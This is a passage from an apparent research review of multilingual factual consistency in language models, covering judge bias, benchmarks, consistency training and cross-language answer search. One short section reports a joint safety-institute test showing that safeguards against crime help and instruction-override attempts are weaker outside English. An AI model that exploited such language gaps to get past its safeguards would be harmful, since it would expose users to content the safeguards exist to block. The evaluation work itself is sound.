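Ahmad and colleagues say that RoSh closes 75% of the language gap, but this figure is flattering because English got no correction. Removing only the extra loss outside English would have closed a little under half of the gap. The rest of the 75% comes from reducing a loss that English has too.

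The claims are also narrower than the paper suggests. Its list shows that all 1,500 come from 18 templates, such as "S and O are twin cities", though the paper describes them as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts. Claims about twin cities, shared borders and official languages make up 73% of the total. None of the templates resembles a rumour about an election or a vaccine. The seven other languages are all widely spoken, and a one-word verdict is weak evidence of how a model would handle a paragraph.

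A faulty test can easily produce a false language gap. In the study, DeepSeek-67B first ran with a faulty component that deleted all non-Latin text, so every Arabic, Chinese and Russian prompt reached the model empty. Its Chinese score rose from 0.501 to 0.855 after the fault was fixed.

### The same content, a different mark

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models grade the same answers in different languages, on five tasks covering 25 languages in total. They measured agreement between languages with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when verdicts match no more often than by chance and 1 when they always match. They report an average of about 0.3, although the yes-or-no results in their table average 0.24.

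A low kappa can be misleading here because it discounts agreement expected by chance. All the answers were correct, so a good judge should accept nearly everything, and two judges who do that will often agree by chance. On one reading test, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14, which implies that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. On maths questions, GPT-4o's verdicts matched only about 80% of the time, which is a real problem. Even high agreement doesn't show that a judge can detect errors, because one that accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 100% on all of these tests.

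In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) fixed that flaw by mixing right and wrong answers in equal numbers. They report low agreement even for strong models. On a test about story endings, GPT-4.1 was right 94.6% of the time with a kappa of 0.29. Either these two figures come from different data or one of them is wrong. If the right verdict is the same in both languages, a judge that is right 94.6% of the time must give matching verdicts at least 89% of the time, which would put kappa at nearly 0.8 or above.

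Fu and Lu also propose a remedy: showing a judge model its own conflicting verdicts from several languages and asking it to reconsider. On a test about cause and effect, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 82.8% to 85.4%. With a small Qwen model, accuracy peaked after three rounds and then fell, while agreement across languages kept rising.

Ki and colleagues cite Fu and Lu's paper as their reason for grading each WALDO answer only against a reference in the same language. The precaution is sensible, but Fu and Lu's judge graded each language separately, so the paper did not test comparisons between languages.

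Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave seven AI judges, including GPT-5.1, exam questions with one right and one wrong answer, one in English and the other in one of 14 languages. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer whether or not it was right. When the question was in the other language, some still favoured English and some switched to favouring that language. Even with both answers in the same language, judges did best in European languages and worst in Swahili and Yorùbá, where two of the open models performed close to chance. So a developer who asks a judge whether a Yorùbá answer is as good as the English one may mostly be measuring the judge's bias towards English.

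Scores for single answers can show the opposite bias. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges and reward models the same professionally translated material in 23 languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic versions tended to get the highest marks, while English, French and Italian versions got the lowest, a difference of about half a point on a five-point scale. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern.

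The usual way of testing a judge doesn't reveal this, because it checks whether the judge scores the better of two answers higher. A judge that adds half a point to every Hindi answer will still rank two Hindi answers correctly. The extra half point becomes a problem when a developer sets one pass mark for all languages. On safety questions, one reward model picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but it passed 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. These tests measured chat quality and safety, so they don't show how many false facts would get through, but a false answer that scores half a point too high would also be more likely to pass.

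Separate pass marks for each language would help, but software would first have to identify the language. When Zhou, Resck and colleagues wrapped Hindi text in English, a language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and the share that passed rose from 50% to 75%.

Earlier studies, including Fu and Liu's, found that judges gave lower marks in languages with less text. The type of answer may explain the conflict. A judge that reads a language badly can only err by marking too low when every answer is correct, but when some answers are bad, it can also miss their faults and mark too high. A developer therefore can't fix a judge by adding a fixed amount to its marks in each language, or subtracting one.

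### Who checks the judge?

The obvious way to check an automated judge is to have people grade a sample in each language and compare the grades. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used automated judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with people or with known answers, but sometimes only in some of the languages. One team built a judge for conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers had no such check, and three of those used judges for low-resource languages, including Yorùbá and Nepali.

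*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI safety institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They translated 699 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and gave them to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. A third model graded the replies, and then people graded them too.

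The prompts tested whether the models would help with crime, privacy violations, plagiarism or attempts to override their instructions, not whether their answers were factually accurate. Safeguards were usually weaker outside English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Replies in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili contained more invented or garbled text.

In Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the automated results looked fairly similar across languages, with some outliers, but human language experts then found errors in them. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the gaps between the automated judge and the human experts were largest in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has an enormous amount of digital text, so developers can't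 assume that a judge is safe to use in a language just because so much text exists in it. Vij and colleagues conclude that an automated judge is a promising starting point but still needs human oversight. In a later joint test of AI agents, the UK AI Security Institute likewise advises developers to stress-test the instructions they give a judge.

Human graders need checking too. Most languages in the joint test had few graders, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. In the election test, de la Fuente and colleagues re-reviewed 300 responses. If the analysts who read Spanish had been stricter than those who read English, that would have explained part of the gap between the languages.

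It also matters who designs the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Singapore ran the models, built the tools and led the analysis, while Kenya graded the Kiswahili replies and wrote the section about them. The paper calls this "extractive collaboration". That seems harsh, since the institutes discussed the harm categories together and the Kenyan staff are named as authors. But this division of work limits what the Kenyan graders can catch, because they can mark a bad answer but can't find errors on subjects the test doesn't cover.

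### What developers should publish

An average score can hide a language in which a model does badly. A model that is right 90% of the time in nine languages and 40% in a tenth still averages 85%.

In a brief on weapons and cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, recommends reporting test results by language, and by dialect or script where that matters. It also advises developers to validate automated judges separately in each language and to avoid relying only on machine-translated English tests. The same practices would suit tests of ordinary facts. According to the brief, most multilingual safety tests cover between 10 and 20 languages.

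Developers also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments in February 2026. According to the Forum, developers recognised in them the need for better multilingual abilities and for tests in under-represented languages. Recognising that need does not commit them to publishing a factual error rate for Hausa, and neither document is a law.

Some of the tests needed for such reporting already exist. OpenAI has released MMMLU, the set of exam questions that Zhou, Luo and colleagues used, with professional translations into languages including Swahili and Yorùbá. Anyone can use it to compare a model's accuracy across languages. But the questions were first written in English, so a model could do well on them and still know little about Nigeria. *NaijaFacts*, which native speakers wrote using Nigerian statistics, fills some of that gap. A useful report would include results from both kinds of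 test and state who checked the grading.

### Fact-checkers with AI

Professional fact-checkers could use these models to sort claims without trusting their verdicts. A team of five can't investigate every claim in circulation, but it could start with the ones a model ranks as most doubtful. A person would still find the evidence and decide. Even with RoSh, the models in Ahmad and colleagues' test got about a quarter of the claims wrong in languages other than English. That error rate is far too high for publishing the verdicts but may be low enough for sorting.

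The benefit would vary by language. Llama-3B's uncorrected Arabic scores would put claims in nearly random order, so an Arabic-speaking team would gain almost nothing from the time it put into using the tool. Teams should test the sorting on claims they have already settled in their own language before relying on it.

Treating human verdicts as a neutral answer key is also risky. Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Babaei and colleagues in which ordinary readers judged already fact-checked stories in line with their politics. Professional fact-checkers have methods and editors to guard against this, but they still choose which claims to check and what counts as a fair description. A Spanish and a Moroccan fact-checker could agree on every fact about who governs Ceuta and still give opposite verdicts on whose city it is. If a developer used only the Spanish verdicts to grade answers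 in every language, the judge would mark the Moroccan position as a factual error, and the model's answers would look more accurate the more they favored Spain's position.

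## Does training models to agree across languages work?

Training can make a model's answers agree more across languages, and often makes them more accurate. But most of the evidence comes from short questions and models with at most 14 billion parameters. In the strictest test, even the best result left 88% of the facts wrong in at least one language. One of the leading methods also made models more likely to be wrong in every language at once.

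### Multiplying the probabilities

That method is direct consistency optimization (DCO), which Liu and colleagues propose in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*. It needs the same questions and candidate answers in each language, but nobody has to mark which answers are correct.

Suppose a question has two candidate answers, A and B. (The probabilities in these examples are invented.) In English, the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. In Swahili, it gives A 0.4 and B 0.6. DCO matches each answer with its translation and multiplies the two probabilities, which gives 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for A and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for B. Dividing both by their total, 0.44, gives 0.73 and 0.27, which become the target in both languages. If A is right, a Swahili speaker's chance of getting the right answer rises from 40% to 73%, while an English speaker's falls from 80% to 73%.

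The original probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model, so the target stays fixed during training. For each candidate answer, the training program compares the current model's score with the target and adjusts the model to bring the score closer to it. With more than two languages, the target is the product of the probabilities from all of them.

The multiplication follows from a trade-off. Liu and colleagues want the trained model to stay close to the original, but also to favour answers to which the original assigns a high probability in the other language. They prove that the product is the best balance between these two goals. Training on the trade-off directly would be slow, because the model would have to generate new answers at every step. DCO has the same target but doesn't require generating new answers at every step.

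Developers may not want both languages to move equally, so each language has a strength setting, β:

new English = English × Swahili^β₁, rescaled to add up to 1

new Swahili = Swahili × English^β₂, rescaled to add up to 1

If β₁ is small and β₂ is large, the English answers barely change and the Swahili ones shift toward them. Liu and colleagues choose settings for which β₁ × β₂ = 1. Raising the new Swahili probabilities to the power β₁ then gives Swahili^β₁ × English, which is the new English formula. The model therefore ranks the answers in the same order in both languages, though it may be much more confident in one than in the other.

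That difference in confidence can be large. With β₁ = 0.1 and β₂ = 10, the English probability of A in the example stays at 0.79, but the Swahili probability rises above 0.9999. Real training won't reach the target exactly, but a Swahili speaker who asked such a model the question ten times would almost certainly get the same answer each time, even though the model is much less confident in English.

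### When the confident language is wrong

Multiplying favours the language in which the model is more confident. This helps if confident answers are usually right, as Liu and colleagues found they were for Qwen2.5-14B on MMMLU, the translated exam questions. They measured entropy, which is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one option and about 1.39 when it gives four options equal probability. Entropy averaged 0.41 on questions the model got right and 0.98 on those it got wrong.

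The model will still be confident and wrong on some questions. Suppose the English probabilities are 0.9 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for the right one, while the Swahili ones are 0.3 and 0.7. The products are 0.27 and 0.07, so after rescaling, both languages give the wrong answer a probability of 0.79. A Swahili speaker who usually got the right answer before training now usually gets the wrong one.

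Training also leaves a bilingual checker with fewer disagreements to catch. If the checker gets one answer in each language, the two disagree 33% of the time after training, down from 66% before. If the trained chatbot always gives its most likely answer, they never disagree.

When Liu and colleagues paired English with Yorùbá at equal strengths, the consistency score (RankC, multiplied by 100) rose from 45.7 to 57.2, but accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points in English and 1.2 in Yorùbá. With the strengths set to keep English nearly unchanged, consistency reached only 51.7, but accuracy rose by 3.0 points in English and 1.4 in Yorùbá. A developer comparing the two models on consistency alone would have chosen the first, even though it was less accurate in both languages.

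Swahili did better, gaining 2.3 points at equal strengths while English lost 4.8. With English held nearly fixed, Swahili gained 4.2 points and English stayed about the same. But 54% of the Swahili answers changed in the process. Most of those changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another, or made right answers wrong and offset improvements elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues recommend using the language the model handles best as the anchor, rather than always using English, and choosing the strengths with a small set of test questions. To choose them by accuracy, a developer still needs some known answers in a language where they may be hard to find.

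### How much DCO improves

Liu and colleagues tested nine models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions, commonsense questions and simple facts in a total of 26 languages. The table shows the results of training five of the models on MMMLU in twelve languages at once, without giving them the right answers. The languages were Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish.

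| Model | Consistency before | Gain | Non-English accuracy before, % | Gain, points | English gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.6 | 10.6 | 58.1 | 9.6 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 | 9.4 | 45.8 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6 | 6.5 | 62.3 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 72.2 | 5.3 | 52.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.1 | 2.7 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

Training worked best on Qwen2.5-14B, whose results weren't typical. Aya's answers became noticeably more consistent but hardly more accurate. Qwen3-14B, the most accurate model before training, gained the least in consistency and little in accuracy. That may be because it had less inconsistency to remove, in which case the strongest current models might also gain little.

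Even Qwen2.5-14B fell short of its target, the exact product of its probabilities, which Liu and colleagues calculate would have been right 77.0% of the time. If that figure covers the same twelve languages, training raised accuracy almost to that level in English, to 76.5%, but only about halfway in the other languages, to 67.7%.

The gains were larger on tests of simple facts, such as completing "Berlin is the capital of" from a list of about ten words. Here Liu and colleagues trained models on English and one other language at a time. Qwen2.5-14B's average accuracy outside English rose from 38.6% to 52.8%, and the other large models gained between 12 and 18 points. The method also worked without English: when they trained Qwen2.5-14B on Korean and French together, accuracy rose from 41% to 52% in Korean and from 37% to 54% in French.

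Training a model to agree across languages in one subject can also improve its answers in others. After training on 390 high-school microeconomics questions, Qwen2.5-14B became about 11 points more consistent on anatomy and on college maths. Its accuracy outside English rose by 3.8 points in anatomy and 12.4 in college maths. Microeconomics questions can't have taught it anatomy, so the training must have helped it use what it already knew, or handle multiple-choice questions better in other languages.

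Known answers still help. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on pairs of right and wrong answers instead, its non-English accuracy rose by 13.9 points rather than 9.6. CALM, another method that doesn't need known answers, trains each language towards the answer that most languages chose. It did worse than DCO and lowered Llama's non-English accuracy by 5.0 points. CALM's majority vote counts a guess as much as a confident answer, whereas DCO's multiplication gives the guess less weight.

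### Four methods on the same facts

Von Rad and colleagues used PolyFact to compare DCO with three other methods, on the mostly English OLMo-2-7B and the more multilingual Qwen-2.5-7B.

The simplest alternative is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on the right answer to each question in each language separately, without comparing answers across languages.

*CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own English answer as the reference, or pivot, for other languages. The model writes 30 answers to the same question in each language, and a program picks the English answer that best matches the other English ones. In every other language, the program marks the answer closest to that reference as preferred and the furthest one as rejected, and training makes the preferred answer more likely. Zhang and colleagues warn that a poor English reference can lead the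 program to prefer poor answers in other languages. Choosing the most typical English answer reduces this risk, but doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time.

Von Rad and colleagues designed the fourth method themselves. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The model answers each question eight times in each of twelve languages. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong option earns nothing, and an answer that isn't among the options loses half a point. A set of twelve answers, one per language, earns a bonus point if all of them are right. The program then compares each reward with the others across all the languages. If the model does equally well in every language, it learns nothing from that question, so training concentrates on facts it gets right in some languages and not in others.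 Unlike DCO, this method rewards agreement only when the answers are right, but it needs an answer key.

The first two columns of figures in the table come from PolyFact's four-option questions. The last two come from KLAR, a test in which models complete a fact without any options, in seven languages from the training set and ten others.

| Model and method | Right in all twelve languages, % | Wrong in all twelve, % | No options, trained languages, % right | No options, new languages, % right |
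|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, before | 1.7 | 1.5 | 24.6 | 13.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.8 | 1.1 | 25.9 | 13.0 |
| DCO | 6.4 | 4.1 | 30.9 | 17.3 |
| CM-Align | 4.3 | 1.6 | 36.4 | 22.2 |
| Pooled rewards | 1.9 | 1.4 | 33.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen, before | 5.3 | 1.7 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7 | 1.5 | 50.5 | 39.9 |
| DCO | 11.8 | 3.0 | 47.1 | 35.9 |
| CM-Align | 6.9 | 1.9 | 53.3 | 39.0 |
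| Pooled rewards | 7.7 | 1.7 | 57.1 | 44.0 |

DCO raised all-language accuracy the most, but it also clearly raised the share of facts that the models got wrong in every language. After DCO, OLMo got about 96 more of the 2,039 test facts right in all twelve languages and about 53 more wrong in all twelve. For those 53, comparing languages no longer turns up a right answer. The two methods that use an answer key, supervised fine-tuning and pooled rewards, didn't have this side effect. Von Rad and colleagues mention in general terms that training may spread a wrong fact to more languages, and DCO seems to do this in their own results.

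All-language accuracy stayed low with every method. The best result, 11.8%, was more than double Qwen's starting point, but for nearly nine in ten questions, the model still gave a wrong answer in at least one of the twelve languages.

DCO's advantage disappeared when Qwen wrote answers without being given options. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that DCO mainly moves probability between answers listed in the prompt. That would be a serious limitation for a chatbot, since people rarely supply the options. On this test, CM-Align worked best for OLMo and pooled rewards worked best for Qwen. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that an English reference suits a model that is much stronger in English than in other languages, while pooled rewards suit a more multilingual one. This is plausible, but two models are too few to establish it, and they differ in more than their mix of languages.

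Some of the improvement probably comes from answering in the right language rather than recalling more facts. After training with pooled rewards, for example, OLMo ranked "Londres" above "London" in Spanish. This helps the reader, but less than replacing a false answer with a true one, and the test counts both equally.

The results for new languages are encouraging but uneven. With pooled rewards, OLMo gained 12.6 points in Catalan, 11.5 in Dutch and 10.7 in Vietnamese, but lost 2.1 in Greek and 0.4 in Hebrew. The other five new languages were Hungarian, Korean, Persian, Turkish and Ukrainian. All ten have far more digital text than Igbo or Hausa.

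None of the four methods improved Qwen's accuracy on harder exam questions, and most of the losses were larger in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili than in the other nine languages. Accuracy in those three languages fell by 3.2 points with CM-Align, 2.9 with supervised fine-tuning and 2.1 with pooled rewards. DCO lowered it by only 0.5 points but didn't make the exam answers any more consistent. DCO's benefits didn't carry over from simple facts to exams here, although they did carry over from one exam subject to another in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

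### More translated text made things worse

If models don't connect languages well enough, showing them more translations seems an obvious remedy. Before applying the other methods, von Rad and colleagues trained both models further on 235.5 million word fragments, mostly from TED talks with translations in several of the twelve languages.

Training on translated text made both models less accurate on questions without answer options. Qwen's accuracy fell by 8.8 points in the trained languages and 12.0 in the new ones, and OLMo's fell by 7.5 and 5.0. Training with DCO afterwards didn't repair this. OLMo scored 30.9% in the trained languages after DCO alone, but about 17.5% when it was trained on the translated text first.

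OLMo's accuracy on four-option questions hardly changed, so the extra training probably hadn't erased the facts. Von Rad and colleagues think the extra text disrupted how the models write answers. Each training passage put several translations of the same sentence side by side, an odd pattern to learn for answering questions. Qwen's accuracy also fell on the four-option questions, by 5.2 points in the nine higher-resource languages, so disrupted writing can't fully explain its decline.

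This result comes from giving a finished model a small amount of one kind of text. It doesn't show that translations are harmful when they are part of the original training.

### Training a model to choose between two articles

The methods described so far train models on facts they recall. Query-language preference is a different problem, because the model is given the facts in its prompt. Ki and colleagues tried to remove this preference from three open models with 8 billion parameters each, using the conflicting French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali articles in WALDO.

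The training used adapters, small sets of extra numbers added to a model whose original numbers stay fixed. One version made the original fact more likely when the question was in English. The other also made the altered fact less likely and kept the original fact likely when the question was in the article's own language.

The table shows the remaining language gap, in percentage points, on questions that the adapters had not seen in training.

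| Model | Before | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59.0 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 58.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Ki and colleagues describe this as reducing the gap "by up to 61.5%", but that figure is in percentage points. Llama's gap fell from 63.0 to 1.5, which is a reduction of about 98%.

The result is impressive, but the training requires knowing in advance which account is right. In WALDO, the researchers know because they made up the false one. WALDO also always puts the true account in the non-English article and the false one in the English article, so a model could close the gap by learning to follow the non-English article whenever the two disagree. Ki and colleagues report that the gap also shrank when they swapped the true and false accounts. But a model that always followed the non-English article would have a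 small gap in that test too, while giving the false answer in both languages. Ruling this out requires checking which account the model gives, as well as whether its answer changes with the language of the question.

This training also doesn't teach a model to report unresolved conflicts, which Ki and colleagues recommend, because its goal is a single preferred answer. Applied to Ceuta, it would teach the model to give the same account in every language, either Spain's or Morocco's. Training a model to report the conflict would require examples in which the right answer describes both accounts.

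### Mixing languages in the same sentence

Another approach is code-switching, which replaces some words in a training text with words from another language. Researchers hope that a model trained on the English and Arabic names for Paris in the same contexts will treat them as names for the same city.

The evidence conflicts. Ai and colleagues compared versions of XLM-R, an older model that predicts missing words. Training on code-switched text, which mixes languages, made its predictions clearly more consistent, especially for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Training that explicitly matched words with their translations also helped. Teaching models to follow instructions in many languages did little to improve consistency.

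Gaber and colleagues also tested code-switching in their smaller model, using invented facts in English and Arabic. They tried several amounts of mixing, but their score for how well facts carry over between the languages rose only from 0.9% to 2.2%. Pushing the model's internal numbers for matching passages closer together raised the score to 2.5%. Both results were far below the 12.6% they reached by replacing Arabic words with English ones.

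In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English, Dutch and Chinese text, with and without code-switching. The code-switched text made the models represent sentences and their translations more similarly, and the effect lasted through later training on text in one language at a time. The study didn't test recalled facts, so it doesn't contradict Gaber and colleagues' results.

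### Questions that should have different answers

Rewarding agreement across languages can also remove differences that should remain. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, measured this with Gemma 12B in Arabic, Chinese, Greek, Indonesian, Korean and Spanish. They used exam questions with the same right answer everywhere and questions about everyday life whose answers depend on the country. They removed the country's name from the everyday-life questions, so the model had to infer the country from the language.

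All three training methods tested raised accuracy on exam questions and lowered it on everyday questions. Training a model to prefer replies in the language of the question lowered everyday accuracy the most, by 3.4 points, and raised exam accuracy by 1.9. Training on translated instructions and replies lowered everyday accuracy the least, but raised exam accuracy by only 0.9 points.

Some of that loss is debatable, because the test counts only Spain's answer as correct when a question is in Spanish. A model that asked which country the person was in would be more useful than one that guessed.

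Liu and colleagues give the same warning about their own method, DCO, which is not one of these three. Developers could train only on facts that are the same everywhere, such as capitals, but that might not avoid the problem. If training on microeconomics makes answers about anatomy more consistent, training on capitals might make answers about emergency numbers more consistent too.

### Larger models, longer answers and missing languages

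None of these experiments involves a model on the scale of GPT-5.5 or its competitors. The weak gains for Qwen3-14B suggest that DCO may help stronger models less. In maths, however, larger models gained more from training for agreement. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, rewarded Qwen2.5 models for matching the pooled answers from all the training languages, without checking whether those answers were right. Average accuracy rose by 7.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 15.1 for the 7-billion and 21.7 for the 14-billion.

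The gains in maths may not carry over to facts, though. The 14-billion-parameter model doubled its Russian maths score, from 44.0% to 88.4%, but a model can rework a sum it got wrong in Russian, while it can't work out a fact such as when Kreeda Bharti was founded.

Researchers have also barely tested longer answers. When models answered PolyFact questions without options to choose from, their answers were at most ten tokens (word fragments) long. Liu and colleagues ran a small experiment in English and Chinese in which models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option. The reasoning could be long, but only the final choice was scored. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on exam questions rose from 66.2% to 70.1% in English but only from 58.8% to 59.7% in Chinese.

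Such tests don't cover omissions, which were the main problem with the Spanish answers about voting. A training method that compares one short answer with another doesn't reward a model for mentioning a second deadline or an exception. To reward that, a developer would need a way to tell whether two long answers in different languages contain the same facts, which has all the problems of automated judges.

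The results are weakest for languages that models handle poorly, where they matter most. Liu and colleagues left Swahili and Yorùbá out of their main experiment because most of the models did little better than guess in them. PolyFact includes Swahili in the training set, so it doesn't test whether training on other languages improves answers in Swahili. Zhang and colleagues left Swahili out of training, and a small Llama model's score in it still rose from 51.2% to 58.4%, but the test used maths problems and the right answers were available during training. Elhady and colleagues included Swahili in training, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score in it fell from 19.8% to 17.6%.

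*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models to reason in one language at a time and then tested them in others. Skills carried over well between languages with at least a moderate amount of text. Swahili and Telugu benefited less from training in other languages and more from training in their own. If the same is true of factual knowledge, better answers in Hausa or Igbo will require training questions in those languages, and people who can check them.

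## What can be done without retraining the model?

A reader can improve a model's answers by rewording a question or asking it again. A company that builds a chatbot on another company's model can send each question several times, in several languages, and choose among the answers. Someone who runs an open model can also alter its internal numbers while it answers. So far the simpler methods have done better. Searching for an answer across languages raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on two tests, while most attempts to alter a model's internals have achieved much less. But nearly all of these methods give the reader a single answer, so they can hide disagreement as well as reduce it.

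### Asking again and taking a vote

In majority voting, a program sends a model the same question several times and returns the most common answer. This works if the right answer is already the one the model gives most often, as Piratla and colleagues argue it usually is. Suppose a model gives the right year 70% of the time in Swahili and the same wrong year otherwise. A vote over ten answers, with ties broken at random, will be right about 90% of the time. If the model is right only 30% of the time, the vote will be right only about 10% of the time.

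The size of the majority is also useful. Piratla and colleagues found that, on questions that ask for a year, the more a model's ten answers agreed in the source language, the more often its most common answer was the same in other languages. A chatbot could therefore tell the reader when only six of its ten attempts gave the same year. A reader can also ask the question ten times, preferably in a new chat each time so that one answer doesn't influence the next, but few people will.

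Developers sometimes turn down a model's randomness to make its answers repeatable. At the lowest setting, the model always picks the most likely next word fragment, which can make it repeat the same wrong answer. That may be why Gemini 2.5 Flash always gave 1986 as the founding year of Kreeda Bharti at this setting, although its answers at the normal setting centred on the correct year, 1992.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model writes years one digit at a time, and after "19" it gives "8" a probability of 52% and "9" a probability of 48%. After "198", the most likely last digit is "6", at 30%. After "199", it is "2", at 70%. Overall, 1992 has a probability of 34% and 1986 only 16%, so with normal randomness 1992 will be the more common answer. At the lowest randomness setting, the model always picks the most likely next digit, so it answers 1986 every time.

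A reader who asks this model again will get 1986 again and may take that as confirmation. Taking a vote among the ten answers doesn't help either, because they are all the same. Normal randomness doesn't solve the problem. At that setting, single answers about Kreeda Bharti were typically about eight years off the average. Piratla and colleagues asked when Lake Fucino in Italy was declared drained. The correct answer is 1878, but the model always answered 1870 at the lowest randomness setting and averaged 1875 at the normal one. These two examples don't show how often the lowest setting causes errors.

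### English first, or several languages at once

Many services translate a question into English before the model answers it. Piratla and colleagues compared this with a prompt that shows the original question along with translations into up to five other languages. They left out any translation in the script of the fact's source language, so the prompt couldn't reveal the original spelling of a name. For a Hindi question about a fact whose source language is German, for example, they included no translations in Latin script.

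The table shows the share of ECLeKTic cases in which each model was right in both the source and the target language.

| Model | Question alone, % | English first, % | Five translations added, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3 | 54.7 | 55.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2 | 41.9 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 27.9 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.7 | 36.2 | 35.7 |

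Adding five translations helped every model. English-first helped three of the five (the paper's text says two), and the changes of a point or two could be noise. DeepSeek-R1 gained the most from both methods, but its answers also improved in the source language, from 44.3% to 51.4% with the translations, so some of its gain is unrelated to carrying facts between languages. On MultiLoKo, another test of local knowledge, five translations raised DeepSeek-R1's score by only 3.5 points and GPT-5's by 3.3.

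Real users would probably gain less. The test came with translations that people had checked. A service would have to produce its own and would sometimes get a name wrong, as when "Rock Basement" became "Rock Cellar". Even with the supplied translations, GPT-5 did worse on Hebrew facts asked about in Indonesian and Indonesian facts asked about in Hebrew.

The English-first approach seems to help more in languages that a model handles badly. *No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.1 on exam questions in ten languages, using the model's own translations.

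| Language | Original question, % right | Translated into English, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Spanish | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| Bengali | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| Sinhala | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| Swahili | 71.7 | 79.2 |
| Yorùbá | 39.0 | 61.6 |

Translation raised accuracy from 53.2% to 67.3% even on the worst-translated tenth of the questions. But these questions were originally written in English, so translating them back mostly restores the original wording. Translation might help less with a question originally written in Yorùbá about a town in Yorùbáland.

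The average gain over all ten languages, 9.2 points, is also misleading, because it falls to 4.9 points without Korean. Accuracy in Korean rose from 36.1% to 84.8%, and Wu and colleagues attribute the low starting score to a severe shortage of Korean in the training text. That is hard to believe, since the same model scores 72.0% even in Sinhala. In another of their tests, accuracy in Korean was 77.6% when the model reasoned in Korean before answering, so the low score probably comes from the prompt or the way the program read the answers.

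Translation also improved fact-checking in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026). Given the right evidence, a Llama model judged 17.9% of Romanian claims correctly. Machine translation into English raised this to 50.5%, still well below the model's 80% on English claims. A Qwen model improved much less, from 34.2% to 42.6%.

English-first must stop working below some level of translation quality. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests whether a text survives translation into other languages and back. In a group of low-resource languages that includes Quechua and Amharic, two Qwen3 models scored 0.0 and 0.2, which means their translations were unusable. A round trip is harder than English-first, which needs a translation into English and perhaps a short answer translated back. Still, a service that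 sends Amharic questions through one of these models may answer a different question from the one the reader asked.

### Searching for the answer across languages

English is not always the best language to search in. When Diskind and colleagues asked in Italian where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz had studied, the model translated the question into English and answered with the University of Buenos Aires. When it could choose the language, it switched to Spanish and correctly named the National University of La Plata.

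Their June 2026 study tested six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 235B, across 17 languages. It used ECLeKTic and CLIKE, a set of facts that Wikipedia covers in all the languages tested. Exploring other languages helped every model. The instructions were always in the language of the question, so a person could use the simpler versions without knowing English.

| Method | ECLeKTic, % right | CLIKE, % right |
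|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 38.4 | 54.6 |
| Translate into English, answer, translate back | 47.6 | 66.2 |
| Consider where the fact comes from, then choose a language | 53.1 | 70.4 |
| Thirteen attempts in the question's language | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| Thirteen attempts, choosing a language each time | 59.3 | 75.0 |

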